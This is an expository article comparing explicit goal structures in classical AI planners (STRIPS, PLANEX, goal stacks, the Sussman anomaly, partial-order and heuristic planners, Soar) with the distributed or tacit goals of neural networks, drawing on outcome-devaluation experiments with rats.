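# Explicit goal structures in classical AI and distributed goals in neural networks

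## What counts as an explicit goal, and how flexibility is tested

A goal is a condition that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or preserve, such as one block resting on another, a won game or an answered question. Classical, or symbolic, AI programs, which led the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, usually store their goals in memory as data they can look up, add and delete. Neural networks, which underlie most current systems, learn their behaviour from examples or rewards, and an engineer who inspects one may find nothing resembling a list of goals. Many networks still achieve their goals reliably. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structured symbols and that networks do not supply them, and researchers have disputed since then whether networks can achieve goals flexibly.

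Some definitions settle the dispute in advance. *GOALIATH*, a theory of human goal-directed behaviour, adopts a definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states", with a reservation about the word "desired". By this definition, a system without such representations has no goals, however well it behaves. Under the wider sense given above, experiments can decide whether it has them.

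### One task, two mechanisms

Suppose one version of a kitchen robot uses a symbolic program to sweeten a cup of tea. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes a symbol as standing for something else, having an arbitrary relation to it (the word "dog" does not look like a dog), and being able to combine with other symbols to form new ones. The program's rules respond to the form of these combinations. Its memory holds the goal "drink is sweet", a description of the present state ("drink is not sweet", "spoon is empty"), and a list of actions, each with its required conditions and effects.

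The program compares the goal with the present state and finds a mismatch. It searches the list for an action that makes a drink sweet, and finds "tip a spoonful of sugar into the drink". That action needs a full spoon, so the program adopts the subgoal "spoon is full". A subgoal is a goal adopted because achieving it helps to achieve another. The robot fills the spoon, tips it, updates the description, finds that the state now matches the goal, and stops. If someone deletes "drink is sweet" beforehand, the robot does nothing, although its memory still holds all its information about sugar and spoons.

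The other version runs a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit carries a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives or suppresses another. A unit computes its activation *a* from its inputs *x* as

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*),

where the *w*s are the weights, *b* is a constant called the bias, and *f* often squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Take an output unit that makes the robot tip its spoon. One input is 1 when a full spoon is above the cup, and has a weight of 4; another is 1 once sugar has gone into the cup, and has a weight of −6; the bias is −2. With a full spoon and no sugar in the cup the sum is 2, which the usual squeezing function (the logistic function) turns into 0.88, and the robot tips. With sugar already in the cup the sum is −4, the activation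 falls to 0.02, and it does not.

Larger networks have one or more hidden layers of units between the inputs and outputs, which let them respond to combinations of inputs. A training procedure sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the movement a demonstrator made in the same situation, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights usually stay fixed afterwards. The people who chose the demonstrations wanted sweet tea, but the example network has stored only which movement goes with which situation.

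In a localist representation, each unit in a network stands for one thing, such as sugar, honey or salt. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. With four units, for example, sugar might be 1110, honey 1101 and salt 0011. Sugar and honey share two active units, while sugar and salt share only one, so what the network learns about sugar carries over more to honey than to salt.

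A goal spread over a thousand units still counts as explicit if the system can replace that pattern, leave the rest of its knowledge unchanged, and behave according to the new goal. An essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, finds considerable evidence that networks represent many variables as directions, meaning fixed proportions of activity across many units. Failing to find a single "goal neuron" is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an explicit goal. The essay also expresses doubt that networks represent everything they compute this way, so a search for directions may fail too, even in a network that behaves as though it had the goal.

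### Explicit, implicit and tacit goals

An **explicit goal** is a stored item that specifies what the system should achieve. The system must be able to read, change or delete this item separately from its other knowledge, and the item must affect what the system does. The comment "make the tea sweet" in a robot's code specifies an end, but it isn't an explicit goal because the robot would behave the same without it.

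An **implicit goal** is not stored itself but can be inferred from other things the system stores. If a robot stores "serve every guest's tea as the guest likes it" and "this guest likes tea sweet", serving this guest sweet tea is an implicit goal until the robot infers it and stores it. A **tacit goal** is an outcome the system's behaviour tends toward, though nothing in the system represents it.

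The terms "explicit", "implicit" and "tacit" come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who applied them to representations of every kind. Spitzer discusses two examples. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator represents the rules of arithmetic only tacitly, because engineers built its circuits to conform to those rules, and the circuits produce 4 from 2 + 2 without looking up any rule.

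In Dennett's best-known case, which concerns a goal, the designer of a chess program told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any of its many levels of explicit representation, meant "I should get my queen out early".

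In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked what inside such a machine could make the remark true. He began by looking at the running system instead of the program's text. A program might have a rule that, in certain circumstances, creates the goal of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. No line mentions deploying the queen early, but the goal "deploy the queen" appears in memory when the program runs. That goal is explicit, and Cummins set the case aside as uninteresting.

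Cummins then described machines that bring the queen out early without ever constructing that goal. One considers its pieces in order, lowest-rated first, and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, so the search reaches the queen far too soon. Another uses weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them, and the queen has to come out to protect the knights. The opponents are as responsible for this as the program is, and Cummins remarked that the goal is really theirs. He called these cases "control-implicit" and "domain-implicit", but the labels can mislead. Neither machine stores anything from which the goal follows, so both goals are tacit in the terms defined above.

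A case closer to the network in the kitchen is a chess program that contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer believed in deploying the queen early, but Cummins argued that the running system executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The system cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or weigh evidence against it. If a copy of the program is stored on a disk, a separate piece of software, the interpreter, reads it and runs the chess player.

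Doing without a stored goal has advantages. Cummins compared an expert and a novice at repairing appliances. When a machine will not start, the expert checks the plug. The novice has the goal of starting the machine and the belief that unplugged machines do not start, and must work out from these that the plug needs checking. The expert is faster, and the two will probably make different kinds of errors.

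Spitzer objects to the claim that tacit cases involve no representation. The calculator's circuitry carries information about how to add and has the function of carrying it, which is enough on one influential account of representation. If she is right, "nothing in the system represents it" is too strong a description of a tacit goal. But her account keeps the difference that matters for flexibility: a system uses an explicit representation, whereas a tacit one is whatever structure gives the system its disposition, such as the calculator's circuitry, which the calculator cannot look up and amend.

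Claims about tacit goals can still be tested. *Intentional policy graphs*, a method for explaining the behaviour of artificial agents, treats a desire as an observer's hypothesis that the agent will take certain actions in certain situations. In the cooking game Overcooked, one such hypothesis is that an agent holding soup will take it to the serving point. The agent's behaviour can support this hypothesis without showing that the agent stores a goal of serving soup.

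### Five tests of flexibility

Flexible goal pursuit means reaching the same end when circumstances, available means or the combination of tasks change, and changing behaviour when the end changes. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* gives the usual reason for thinking this requires a goal: a goal state coordinates behaviour while circumstances shift and plans need revision. Five tests split the definition into parts that an experimenter can vary separately.

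| Test | Example in the kitchen | Where learned reactions may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changed starting state | The spoon is in a closed drawer | The demonstrations never included a closed drawer |
| Substituted means | The sugar has run out, but there is honey | The learned movements suit a sugar bowl |
| New combination of known subtasks | The robot has sweetened tea and has heated soup, and must now sweeten soup | It learned each movement only in its own setting |
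| Stopping when the goal is already met | Someone has already put honey in the tea | The only cue for stopping is sugar in the cup |
| Changed goal without retraining | The guest now wants lemon and no sugar | The preference for sugar lies in the weights |

The small network above passes the stopping test when the sweetener is sugar, because of a single negative weight, but fails it when the sweetener is honey. One more input and a few more demonstrations would fix that. A network may pass any of the first four tests because its training happened to cover the case, so a pass means little unless the tester knows what the training contained. Failure is also ambiguous, since a program that explicitly stores the goal "drink is sweet" will still fail when the sugar bowl is empty if its actions don't include adding honey.

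The same problem arises in animal research. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated two well-known planning studies, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens, using a model in which a state acquires value from the states that tend to follow it. The simulations reproduced the key patterns in the results. The paper concludes only that associative learning remains a possible explanation of what looked like flexible planning.

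Changing the goal makes it harder to explain behaviour by earlier training. If behaviour switches as soon as the goal changes, without new practice, a representation of the goal or its value must be influencing the choice of action, unless training covered both goals and a cue distinguishes them.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists run a laboratory version of the changed-goal test called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to perform an action for a food, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, and the animal can then perform the action again.

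Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days; in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then taught one group an aversion to the food they had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) says they did this by pairing eating with illness from an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats were given the lever again, with pressing no longer producing food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

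Sickness or a general loss of appetite cannot account for the difference between the groups, because both had been ill and both had come to dislike a food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were of comparable strength. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something nasty. The treatment would not have changed a habit that only linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, since such a habit includes no record of the food. Adams and Dickinson therefore discussed their results as bearing on whether the animal's learning encodes the reward.

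Whether an animal passes this test can depend on how much training it has had. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training pressed a lever less after filling up on the flavour they had earned with it than after filling up on another. Extended practice often, but not always, removes this sensitivity, and psychologists then call the action a habit. The same animal's lever pressing can therefore change from goal-directed to something much closer to the kitchen network's behaviour.

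In 2005 experiments, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever (half learned the reverse order). The rats then worked for sugar solution in a single session. Eight received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the first group performed the action nearest the reward less than the second group did, but performed the earlier action just as much. In a second experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately, and some tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but did not change the later one. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a more automatic response to reward cues controls the action close to the reward, while the earlier action depends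 on the value the animal has itself experienced.

A tester who changes a goal has to make sure that the change has registered, or a flexible system will look rigid. A drop in responding may also come from a fairly automatic process. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a more specific test. Rats learn two actions that earn two different foods, then eat one of the foods freely for an hour, which devalues it. Both actions are then available, but neither is rewarded. A general loss of drive should weaken both actions. If the rats avoid only the action that earned the devalued food, they must have kept track of which action earns which food.

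*The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets two requirements for calling an action goal-directed: the agent must know what the action brings about, and must select it using a representation of the desired outcome. Devaluation is good evidence that information about the outcome and its present worth guides the action, but it does not establish the format of that information. The data on pressing fit either a separate item that the animal's brain can replace, as in the symbolic program, or an association spread through a network.

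### Three questions that are easily confused

Arguments about goals in machines often run together three claims, and evidence for one of them can pass for evidence for another.

A program can pursue explicit goals flexibly without a goal stack, a last-in, first-out list from which the program takes the newest subgoal first and removes it when achieved. If the sugar is in a jar with a lid, the robot's stack might hold "drink is sweet", then "spoon is full" above it, then "lid is off" at the top. A program could instead keep these goals in an unordered set and work on whichever is easiest at the moment. People can also describe going on holiday in layers, as packing, fetching the car, loading it and driving off, but *Everyday robotic action* points out that the system that acts need not have separate levels matching this description. Rival models of coffee-making disagree on this point.

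Evidence about whether a system needs an explicit goal at run time, in any arrangement, has to come from the running system, as Cummins insisted. The most direct experiment is to change or delete the item thought to represent the goal and see whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly.

An explicit goal might be necessary only while someone designs the system or while it learns. The trainers of the kitchen network, for example, may have scored every attempt by the sweetness of the tea. Their goal would then have shaped all the weights, but the finished network need not contain a copy of it. Evolution is a possible counterexample even to this weaker requirement. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* observes that many animals pursue reproductive success fairly effectively through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere. Natural selection, which produced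 those behaviours, stores no goal either.

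## How STRIPS planners use a goal stack

The symbolic tea-making program in the previous section used means-ends analysis, choosing actions that would reduce the difference between the goal and the present situation. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built this method into the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gives an early account of it. GPS had three kinds of goals: to transform one situation into another, to reduce a particular difference between two situations, and to apply an operator, meaning an action or rule that changes the situation. If an operator did not yet fit the situation, GPS treated the mismatch as another difference to reduce. It used a table to look up which operators reduced which differences.

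### World models and operators

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), combined means-ends analysis with automated logical proof. It planned for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. The program represented the world as a set of logical formulas, such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), which means that box 1 is in room 2. Its goal was also a formula, which could be as general as "some box is in room R1", without specifying which box.

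Shakey's previous planner treated the whole task as one proof. It tried to prove that a state existed in which the goal was true, then read the plan off the proof. It therefore needed axioms stating what each action left unchanged. After each move of the robot, it might have to prove that an untouched box was still in its place. Researchers call this the frame problem. According to *Research and Applications* (Raphael, 1970), a report on the robot project, the approach became extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations.

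STRIPS uses proof only to answer questions about a single state, and handles change by editing the model. Each operator has three parts. The one for pushing an object *b* through a door *d* from room *r*₁ to room *r*₂ looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | *b* is in *r*₁; the robot is in *r*₁; *d* connects *r*₁ and *r*₂ |
| Delete list | the robot's old location; *b*'s old location |
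| Add list | the robot is in *r*₂; *b* is in *r*₂ |

If *S* is the set of formulas before the action, *D* the delete list and *A* the add list, the new model is

*S*′ = (*S* − *D*) ∪ *A*.

A STRIPS operator changes only the facts named in its add and delete lists. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) say this representation is arguably the program's main technical contribution, but they also call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". Other researchers took years to make it precise.

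### The planning loop

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, set out the inner loop in four steps:

1. Select a goal and try to prove it from the current model. If the proof succeeds, go to step 4.
2. If it fails, choose an operator whose add list would let the proof continue.
3. Make that operator's preconditions a new subgoal and return to step 1.
4. If the goal just proved is the main goal, stop. Otherwise apply the operator whose preconditions it represents, and return to step 1 with the new model.

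The second step replaces GPS's table. When a proof fails, the unfinished part shows which facts are missing, and the program looks for an operator that adds them. This is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the delete lists, so an operator may add the missing fact but remove another that the proof had already used.

Suppose the robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in the neighbouring room R2, and the goal is to have some box in R1. STRIPS cannot prove the goal, but could if BOX1 were in R1, and pushing BOX1 through a door into R1 would add that fact. The preconditions of the push become a subgoal. Two of them already hold, since BOX1 is in R2 and door D1 connects the rooms, but the robot must also be in R2. Going through D1 would put it there, and the preconditions of that action hold. STRIPS applies "go through D1" to the model, finds that the preconditions of the push now hold, applies the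 push, and proves the main goal. It then outputs the two actions as a plan, before the robot has moved.

The goal formula and the subgoals are explicit goals in the sense defined in the previous section. A user can replace "some box is in R1" with another formula without changing the operators, and STRIPS will search for a plan that achieves the new goal. STRIPS creates subgoals only from unmet preconditions, whereas Soar, a later architecture, creates them whenever its knowledge does not determine what to do next.

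### Many goal lists in 1971, one stack in the textbook

A goal often has several relevant operators, and the first one chosen may not lead to a solution. STRIPS therefore searches a tree in which each node pairs a world model with a list of goals, ordered from the newest goal to the main goal. Each list works as a goal stack, since the program works on the first goal and removes it after proving it and applying the corresponding operator. But the tree holds many such lists, and the program can switch from one to another.

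Nilsson and Fikes traced one search in a 1970 technical note, which Raphael reprinted while the program was still unfinished. The robot is at *a*, object B at *b* and object C at *c*. The goal *G*₀ is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. From the initial model *s*₀, the program finds two useful operators, pushing C away and pushing B to *k*. It creates a node for each, (*s*₀, (*G*₁, *G*₀)) and (*s*₀, (*G*₂, *G*₀)), where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the preconditions of the two pushes.

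Following the first node, the program sends the robot to *c* and has it push C to a place *y*, which is left unspecified. The robot must then be beside B to push B to *k*. It is wherever it has just pushed C, so the program sets *y* to *b*, using a later subgoal to settle a detail of an earlier action. In the finished plan, the robot pushes C to B's place and then pushes B to *k*.

The textbook algorithm called goal stack planning simplifies this to a single stack, which holds both goals and actions. It splits a compound goal such as "A on B and B on C" into parts and pushes each one separately, keeping the compound goal underneath so that it can check the whole at the end. Trivedi, in *Problems with GSP and introduction to Plan Space Planning*, describes the method as simple but hard to implement in a way that yields an optimal solution.

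### A blocks-world problem

The blocks world is a table with a few blocks that a robot hand can move one at a time. A block is clear if nothing stands on it. Moving block *x* onto block *y* requires both to be clear. The move deletes "*y* is clear" and *x*'s old position, and adds "*x* is on *y*". If *x* stood on another block, the move also adds that the other block is clear. A second operator moves a clear block to the table, which always has room.

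At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B. Each row lists the goal stack from the top down.

| Stack | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A on B | This is false, so it pushes the action "move A onto B" and the action's preconditions |
| A and B clear; *move A onto B*; A on B | The compound is false, so it pushes the parts |
| A clear; B clear; A and B clear; *move A onto B*; A on B | A is not clear, so it pushes "move C to the table" and its precondition |
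| C clear; *move C to the table*; A clear; B clear; A and B clear; *move A onto B*; A on B | C is clear, so it removes this goal |
| *move C to the table*; A clear; B clear; A and B clear; *move A onto B*; A on B | It applies the action to the model and removes it |
| A clear; B clear; A and B clear; *move A onto B*; A on B | All three conditions hold, so it removes them one after another |
| *move A onto B*; A on B | It applies the action and removes it |
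| A on B | This is true, so it removes the goal, and the stack is empty |

The plan is to move C to the table and then A onto B. The program could also have cleared A by moving C onto B, but that would have covered B, where A needs to go. With a single stack, the program detects this problem only when it checks "B clear". It must then either add moves to clear B again or go back and make a different choice.

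### The Sussman anomaly

Adding one more goal to the same arrangement produces a famous problem, the Sussman anomaly. C is on A, and A and B are on the table, but the goal is now a tower with A on B and B on C. The best plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) says that Gerald Sussman discussed the problem in his 1973 doctoral dissertation.

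If the planner puts "A on B" at the top of the stack, it works as follows.

| Goals on the stack | Moves | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A on B; B on C; both together | C to the table, A onto B | A on B; C alone |
| B on C; both together | A to the table, B onto C | B on C; A alone |
| both together | None, because A is no longer on B; it pushes both parts again | B on C; A alone |
| A on B; B on C; both together | A onto B | A on B on C |

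The program reaches the goal in five moves, two of which put A on B and take it off again. Cardiff University's *Blocks World*, a set of course notes, counts lifting and placing a block as separate steps, so the same plan has ten steps. Cancelling the pairs of steps that undo each other leaves six.

Starting with "B on C" is worse because it takes seven moves. The planner first moves B onto C, which leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. To put A on B, it must take off B and then C before moving A. B is then on the table instead of on C, so the planner has to lift A off, put B on C and put A back.

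Neither order works because the best plan starts one goal, completes the other, and then returns to the first. The planner must clear A as a step toward "A on B", put B on C while both are clear, and then put A on B. A stack does not allow this interruption because the planner must finish a goal and everything pushed above it before starting the other goal.

Tate (1975) analyzed how the original STRIPS and HACKER, Sussman's own program, handle this problem. STRIPS can reverse the order of its goals if the given order fails, and it can retry a goal after another has undone it, though this often makes the plan longer than necessary. Retrying works only if the planner can still restore what it has undone. For example, a robot that has used its last egg for one dish cannot use it for another. In *Interacting Goals*, Tate (1974) suggested searching through interleavings of goals and subgoals,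 so that a planner could suspend one goal halfway and work on another.

The planner wasted moves because the stack made it finish its work on one goal before starting the next, not because the goal was explicit. Storing the combined goal let the planner detect that A was no longer on B. If it had deleted each part once achieved and kept no record of the whole, it would have stopped after four moves with A on the table.

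### How PLANEX carried out a plan

A plan that is correct in the model may still fail when the robot carries it out, because wheels slip, a door is locked, or somebody moves a box. A second program, PLANEX, supervised Shakey while it carried out a plan. Making a new plan after every action would have taken too much computing time, so PLANEX was designed to reuse as much of the old one as possible.

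For each step, the system works out which facts must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes and colleagues call this set a kernel. In a plan of *n* steps, the last kernel, *K*ₙ₊₁, contains what the goal requires. Each earlier one follows from the one after it:

*K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − *A*ᵢ),

where *P*ᵢ is the set of facts that step *i* needs and *A*ᵢ the set that it adds. Everything the remaining steps will need must either be true already or come from one of those steps. The kernels leave out irrelevant facts, such as the position of a chair in another room, so the world can depart from the model in many ways without disturbing the plan.

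Before execution, the system also generalises the plan by replacing constants with variables wherever the logic permits. The box-fetching plan no longer depends on the robot's starting in R1 or on its using door D1. Its kernels then amount to the following:

| Kernel | Facts required | Action if this is the highest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | BOX1 is a box and is in R1 | Stop |
| 2 | The robot is in the same room as BOX1, and a door connects that room to R1 | Push BOX1 through that door |
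| 1 | The robot is in a room next to BOX1's room, and a door connects BOX1's room to R1 | Go into BOX1's room |

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and acts on the first true one it finds. If a push fails to move the box, kernel 2 still holds and the robot pushes again. If someone has already brought BOX1 into R1, kernel 3 holds and the robot stops. But if someone moves BOX1 into a third room with no door to R1, no kernel holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to plan again. Often a few new actions are enough to return the robot to some point in the old plan.

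This handles a changed starting state well, within the limits of what STRIPS can replan. It can also reach a goal by substitute means in some cases. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, a robot must travel through a second room into a third but finds the connecting door locked. PLANEX may be able to reuse the first part of the plan with different values, sending the robot from the second room through a fourth and into the third. In a hypothetical case, a robot plans to push a box under a window so that it can climb up and close the window, but it finds another box already there. PLANEX continues the plan with that box instead. In both cases, an operator for the substitute already exists.

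The stopping test can miss that the original goal has been met, because it checks a narrower condition derived from that goal. The original goal was to have *some* box in R1, but when the system prepares the plan for execution, it writes BOX1 into the last kernel because it used BOX1 to prove the goal. If somebody puts BOX2 in R1 while the robot is on its way, the original goal is true but kernel 3 is still false. By this construction, the robot would go on to fetch BOX1. Fikes and colleagues knew of a more general way to build the kernels, which could have left the choice of box open, but decided against the extra complication. The failure resembles that of the kitchen network that recognised sugar but not honey, even though this system stores an explicit goal.

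STRIPS does best on new combinations of known subtasks. Fikes and colleagues timed it on five increasingly varied tasks with rooms, doors and boxes, in a model of about 160 formulas. In one condition it could use its earlier generalised plans as single, large operators; in the other it had to plan from the basic actions each time. The second task took 3 minutes 54 seconds with the stored plans and 9 minutes 42 seconds without them. The third took 6:34 with them and 7:03 without, and the fourth took 4:37 with them and 14:09 without.

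The fifth task asked the robot to cross into a second room, open a door, go through a third room into a fourth, and push two pairs of boxes together. STRIPS could not solve it from the basic actions, but with the stored plans it found an eleven-step solution in just over nine minutes. One of those plans came from a task in which the robot had pushed three boxes together, and it was general enough to apply to two separate pairs. STRIPS could therefore combine actions, but its search soon became too large unless it could reuse earlier work.

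When the goal changes, STRIPS needs only a new goal formula, but PLANEX alone is not enough because its kernels come from the old goal. PLANEX also assumes that sensor reports are correct. A false reading can make a true kernel appear false, and PLANEX does not recheck it. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson list the even more restrictive assumptions of STRIPS: only one action can happen at a time, actions take effect instantly, and nothing changes except through the plan.

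### Planners without a goal stack

Researchers began developing partial-order planners, such as NOAH and NONLIN, in the mid-1970s. These planners leave actions unordered until they have a reason to order them. Each keeps a set of unsatisfied conditions, which it may work on in any order. It adds actions that satisfy them and records which action supplies each condition and which action needs it. The main goal stays in the plan throughout, usually as the preconditions of a dummy final action.

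For the Sussman anomaly, the planner puts in "move A onto B" and "move B onto C" for the two parts of the goal, and "move C to the table" to clear A. It then looks for actions that would spoil each other's conditions:

- Moving A onto B needs A clear, so C must go to the table first.
- Moving A onto B covers B, and B must be clear to go onto C, so B has to move before A does.
- Moving B onto C covers C, and C must be clear to go to the table, so C has to move before B does.

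These constraints leave one order: move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The planner finds this three-move plan without having to complete either goal before starting the other.

Heuristic-search planners, which became prominent around 2000, return to complete world states and drop the list of subgoals as well. They usually start from the initial state, try the available actions, and estimate how far each resulting state is from the goal. A common way to estimate this is to pretend that actions have no delete lists, so that nothing once achieved is ever undone. In the simplest version, a fact *p* that is already true costs 0, and any other fact costs

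*h*(*p*) = min over actions that add *p* of [1 + the sum of *h*(*q*) over the action's preconditions *q*].

The estimate for a state is the sum of *h* over the parts of the goal. At the start of the Sussman anomaly, "A on B" needs two moves (one to clear A and one to place it) and "B on C" needs one, so the estimate is 3. Three moves are possible. Moving C to the table lowers the estimate to 2, moving B onto C leaves it at 3, and moving C onto B raises it to 4. A planner that always takes the lowest value moves C to the table. From there, moving B onto C gives 1, while moving A onto B gives 2 because B would have to be uncovered again. The planner therefore moves B onto C, then A onto B, which completes the best plan. The estimate can be misleading in other problems because it ignores the facts that actions delete, so these planners keep alternatives to return to.

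This planner never stores "clear A" as a goal. It counts clearing A only as part of its estimate of how hard "A on B" is to achieve. But it still needs the goal formula to compute any estimate, and if a user changes the formula, every estimate changes.

Some heuristic planners bring back subgoals, but without a stack. LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal built on the Fast Downward planner, looks for landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. In the Sussman anomaly, "A is clear" is a landmark. LAMA counts the landmarks still to be reached and combines this count with an estimate that ignores delete lists. It can make progress on any of the remaining landmarks during the search.

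In 2025 researchers still used the LAMA planner as a baseline, including in tests of how well language models plan. Such planners take problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, whose basic form keeps the preconditions, additions and deletions of STRIPS. The actions normally go in one file, and the initial state and the goal in another. To change the goal, a user edits the second file and reruns the same program.

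## How Soar creates subgoals and learns to do without them

Soar creates subgoals when it lacks the knowledge to continue, and it can then learn rules that make them unnecessary. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. It is a cognitive architecture, a set of memories and processes that stays the same from one task to the next while the knowledge in it changes. Newell later proposed it as a theory of the human mind, so experiments on people are also relevant to it.

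### The decision cycle

An operator in Soar is an action, as in STRIPS, but it can also be an internal step such as adding two numbers. STRIPS keeps the preconditions and effects of an operator in one record. Soar divides the same knowledge among independent if-then rules: some propose the operator, some compare it with other operators, and some carry it out. All of them respond to working memory, which holds the current situation, including the active goals. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle of five phases:

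1. Information from the sensors and from other memories enters working memory.
2. All rules that match the situation fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions ("the cup is within reach"), some propose operators, and some create preferences, such as "A is better than B", "A is best" or "reject C".
3. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
4. Rules for the selected operator change working memory or create a motor command.
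5. Commands go out to the motors and other modules, and the cycle begins again.

Whatever a rule adds in the second phase lasts only while the rule's conditions hold. If a rule proposes moving forward when the path is clear, the proposal disappears as soon as an obstacle comes into range. Changes made in the fourth phase remain even after the conditions of the rule that made them stop holding.

### Impasses and substates

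An impasse is a point at which the available knowledge does not settle what to do next. Laird distinguishes three types.

| Impasse | What has happened | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | Create a suitable operator |
| Operator tie or conflict | Rules propose several operators, and the preferences are insufficient or contradict each other | Compare the candidates and add preferences |
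| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected, because no rule can carry it out or because its effect takes time | Carry it out through smaller operators, or wait |

When Soar reaches an impasse, the architecture creates a substate, a new state in working memory linked to the one where the impasse arose. According to the Soar manual, the goal in a substate is to resolve the impasse. The architecture records the type of impasse in the substate, where rules can read it but not change it.

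Within the substate, rules propose, compare and apply operators as usual, and they can access everything in the original state. If these rules are also insufficient, Soar adds another substate, forming a stack. For example, a robot may select the operator "fetch" but have no rule that carries it out directly. In the substate, other rules propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. The robot selects each step according to the situation rather than following a stored list.

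### Resolving a tie by lookahead

Suppose a robot in room R1 has to reach room R4. Its working memory contains the goal "be in R4" and a map. R1 has doors to R2 and R3. R2 has a door to R4, while the way from R3 to R4 leads through a fifth room. The robot has rules for proposing moves but none for choosing between them.

1. Rules propose "go to R2" and "go to R3". No preference favours either, so a tie impasse arises.
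2. The architecture creates a substate. Rules copy the robot's position into it, so that they can simulate moves while the robot stands still.
3. The program simulates going to R3. The map shows no door from R3 to R4, and no rule creates a preference.
4. The program simulates going to R2. The map shows a door from R2 to R4, and a rule adds the preference "go to R2 is best" to the original state.
5. The decision procedure can now select "go to R2" in the original state. This ends the impasse, and the architecture deletes the substate with all its simulated positions. Only the preference survives.

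A harder problem might require a search several moves deep, with further impasses. Soar has no separate planning module for this. The form of the search depends on what the program's rules can evaluate.

A substate can also disappear before its work is finished. In one of Laird's examples, a robot building a tower reaches a tie over which block to move. If a person removes all the blocks but one, the other proposals lapse, the robot selects the remaining operator, and the substate disappears. Soar drops a substate, and any others stacked above it, as soon as a decision becomes possible lower in the stack, whereas textbook goal stack planning removes a goal only once it is true.

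### Where Soar keeps the task goal

The architecture supplies the goal of resolving an impasse, but the program supplies the goal of reaching R4. Laird says Soar has no predefined structure for such goals. A program can put them in working memory in whatever form suits the task, and can keep long-term goals in semantic memory, a separate store of general facts, until they are needed.

In the design that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom published in 1987, each level of the stack had a goal, with slots for a problem space (the set of states and operators relevant to the problem), a current state and an operator. Current Soar has a stack of states instead. Laird notes that researchers have used both "subgoal" and "substate" for its entries, and prefers "substate" because any information about the subgoal is only part of what a state contains. The problem space no longer needs its own slot because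 the conditions on the proposal rules determine which operators the program considers.

A Soar program can even run without an explicit task goal. The example program in the Soar manual builds a tower of three blocks. It starts by proposing six moves and picking one at random, and a single rule halts it when the tower is complete. The manual calls this goal "implicitly represented", but it resembles Cummins's instruction to deploy the queen, which a chess program executes without being able to read. A programmer must rewrite the rule to get a different tower. If the goal were a structure in working memory, a general rule could compare the blocks with it, and the programmer would only need to change the structure.

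### Chunking

Soar learns by chunking. Whenever work in a substate produces a result for the original state, Soar traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts from the original state that those rules tested. It then creates a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action.

In the robot's case, the result was a preference for R2, which depended on the goal, the proposal to go to R2, and the door between R2 and R4. None of the reasoning required these particular rooms, so the new rule can use variables: "If the goal is to be in room *g*, a rule has proposed going to room *x*, and the map shows a door between *x* and *g*, then going to *x* is best."

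| | Before chunking | After chunking |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals in R1 | Go to R2; go to R3 | Go to R2; go to R3 |
| Preferences | None | Going to R2 is best |
| Impasse | Tie | None |
| Work in a substate | Simulates both moves | None |
| Selected operator | Go to R2 | Go to R2 |

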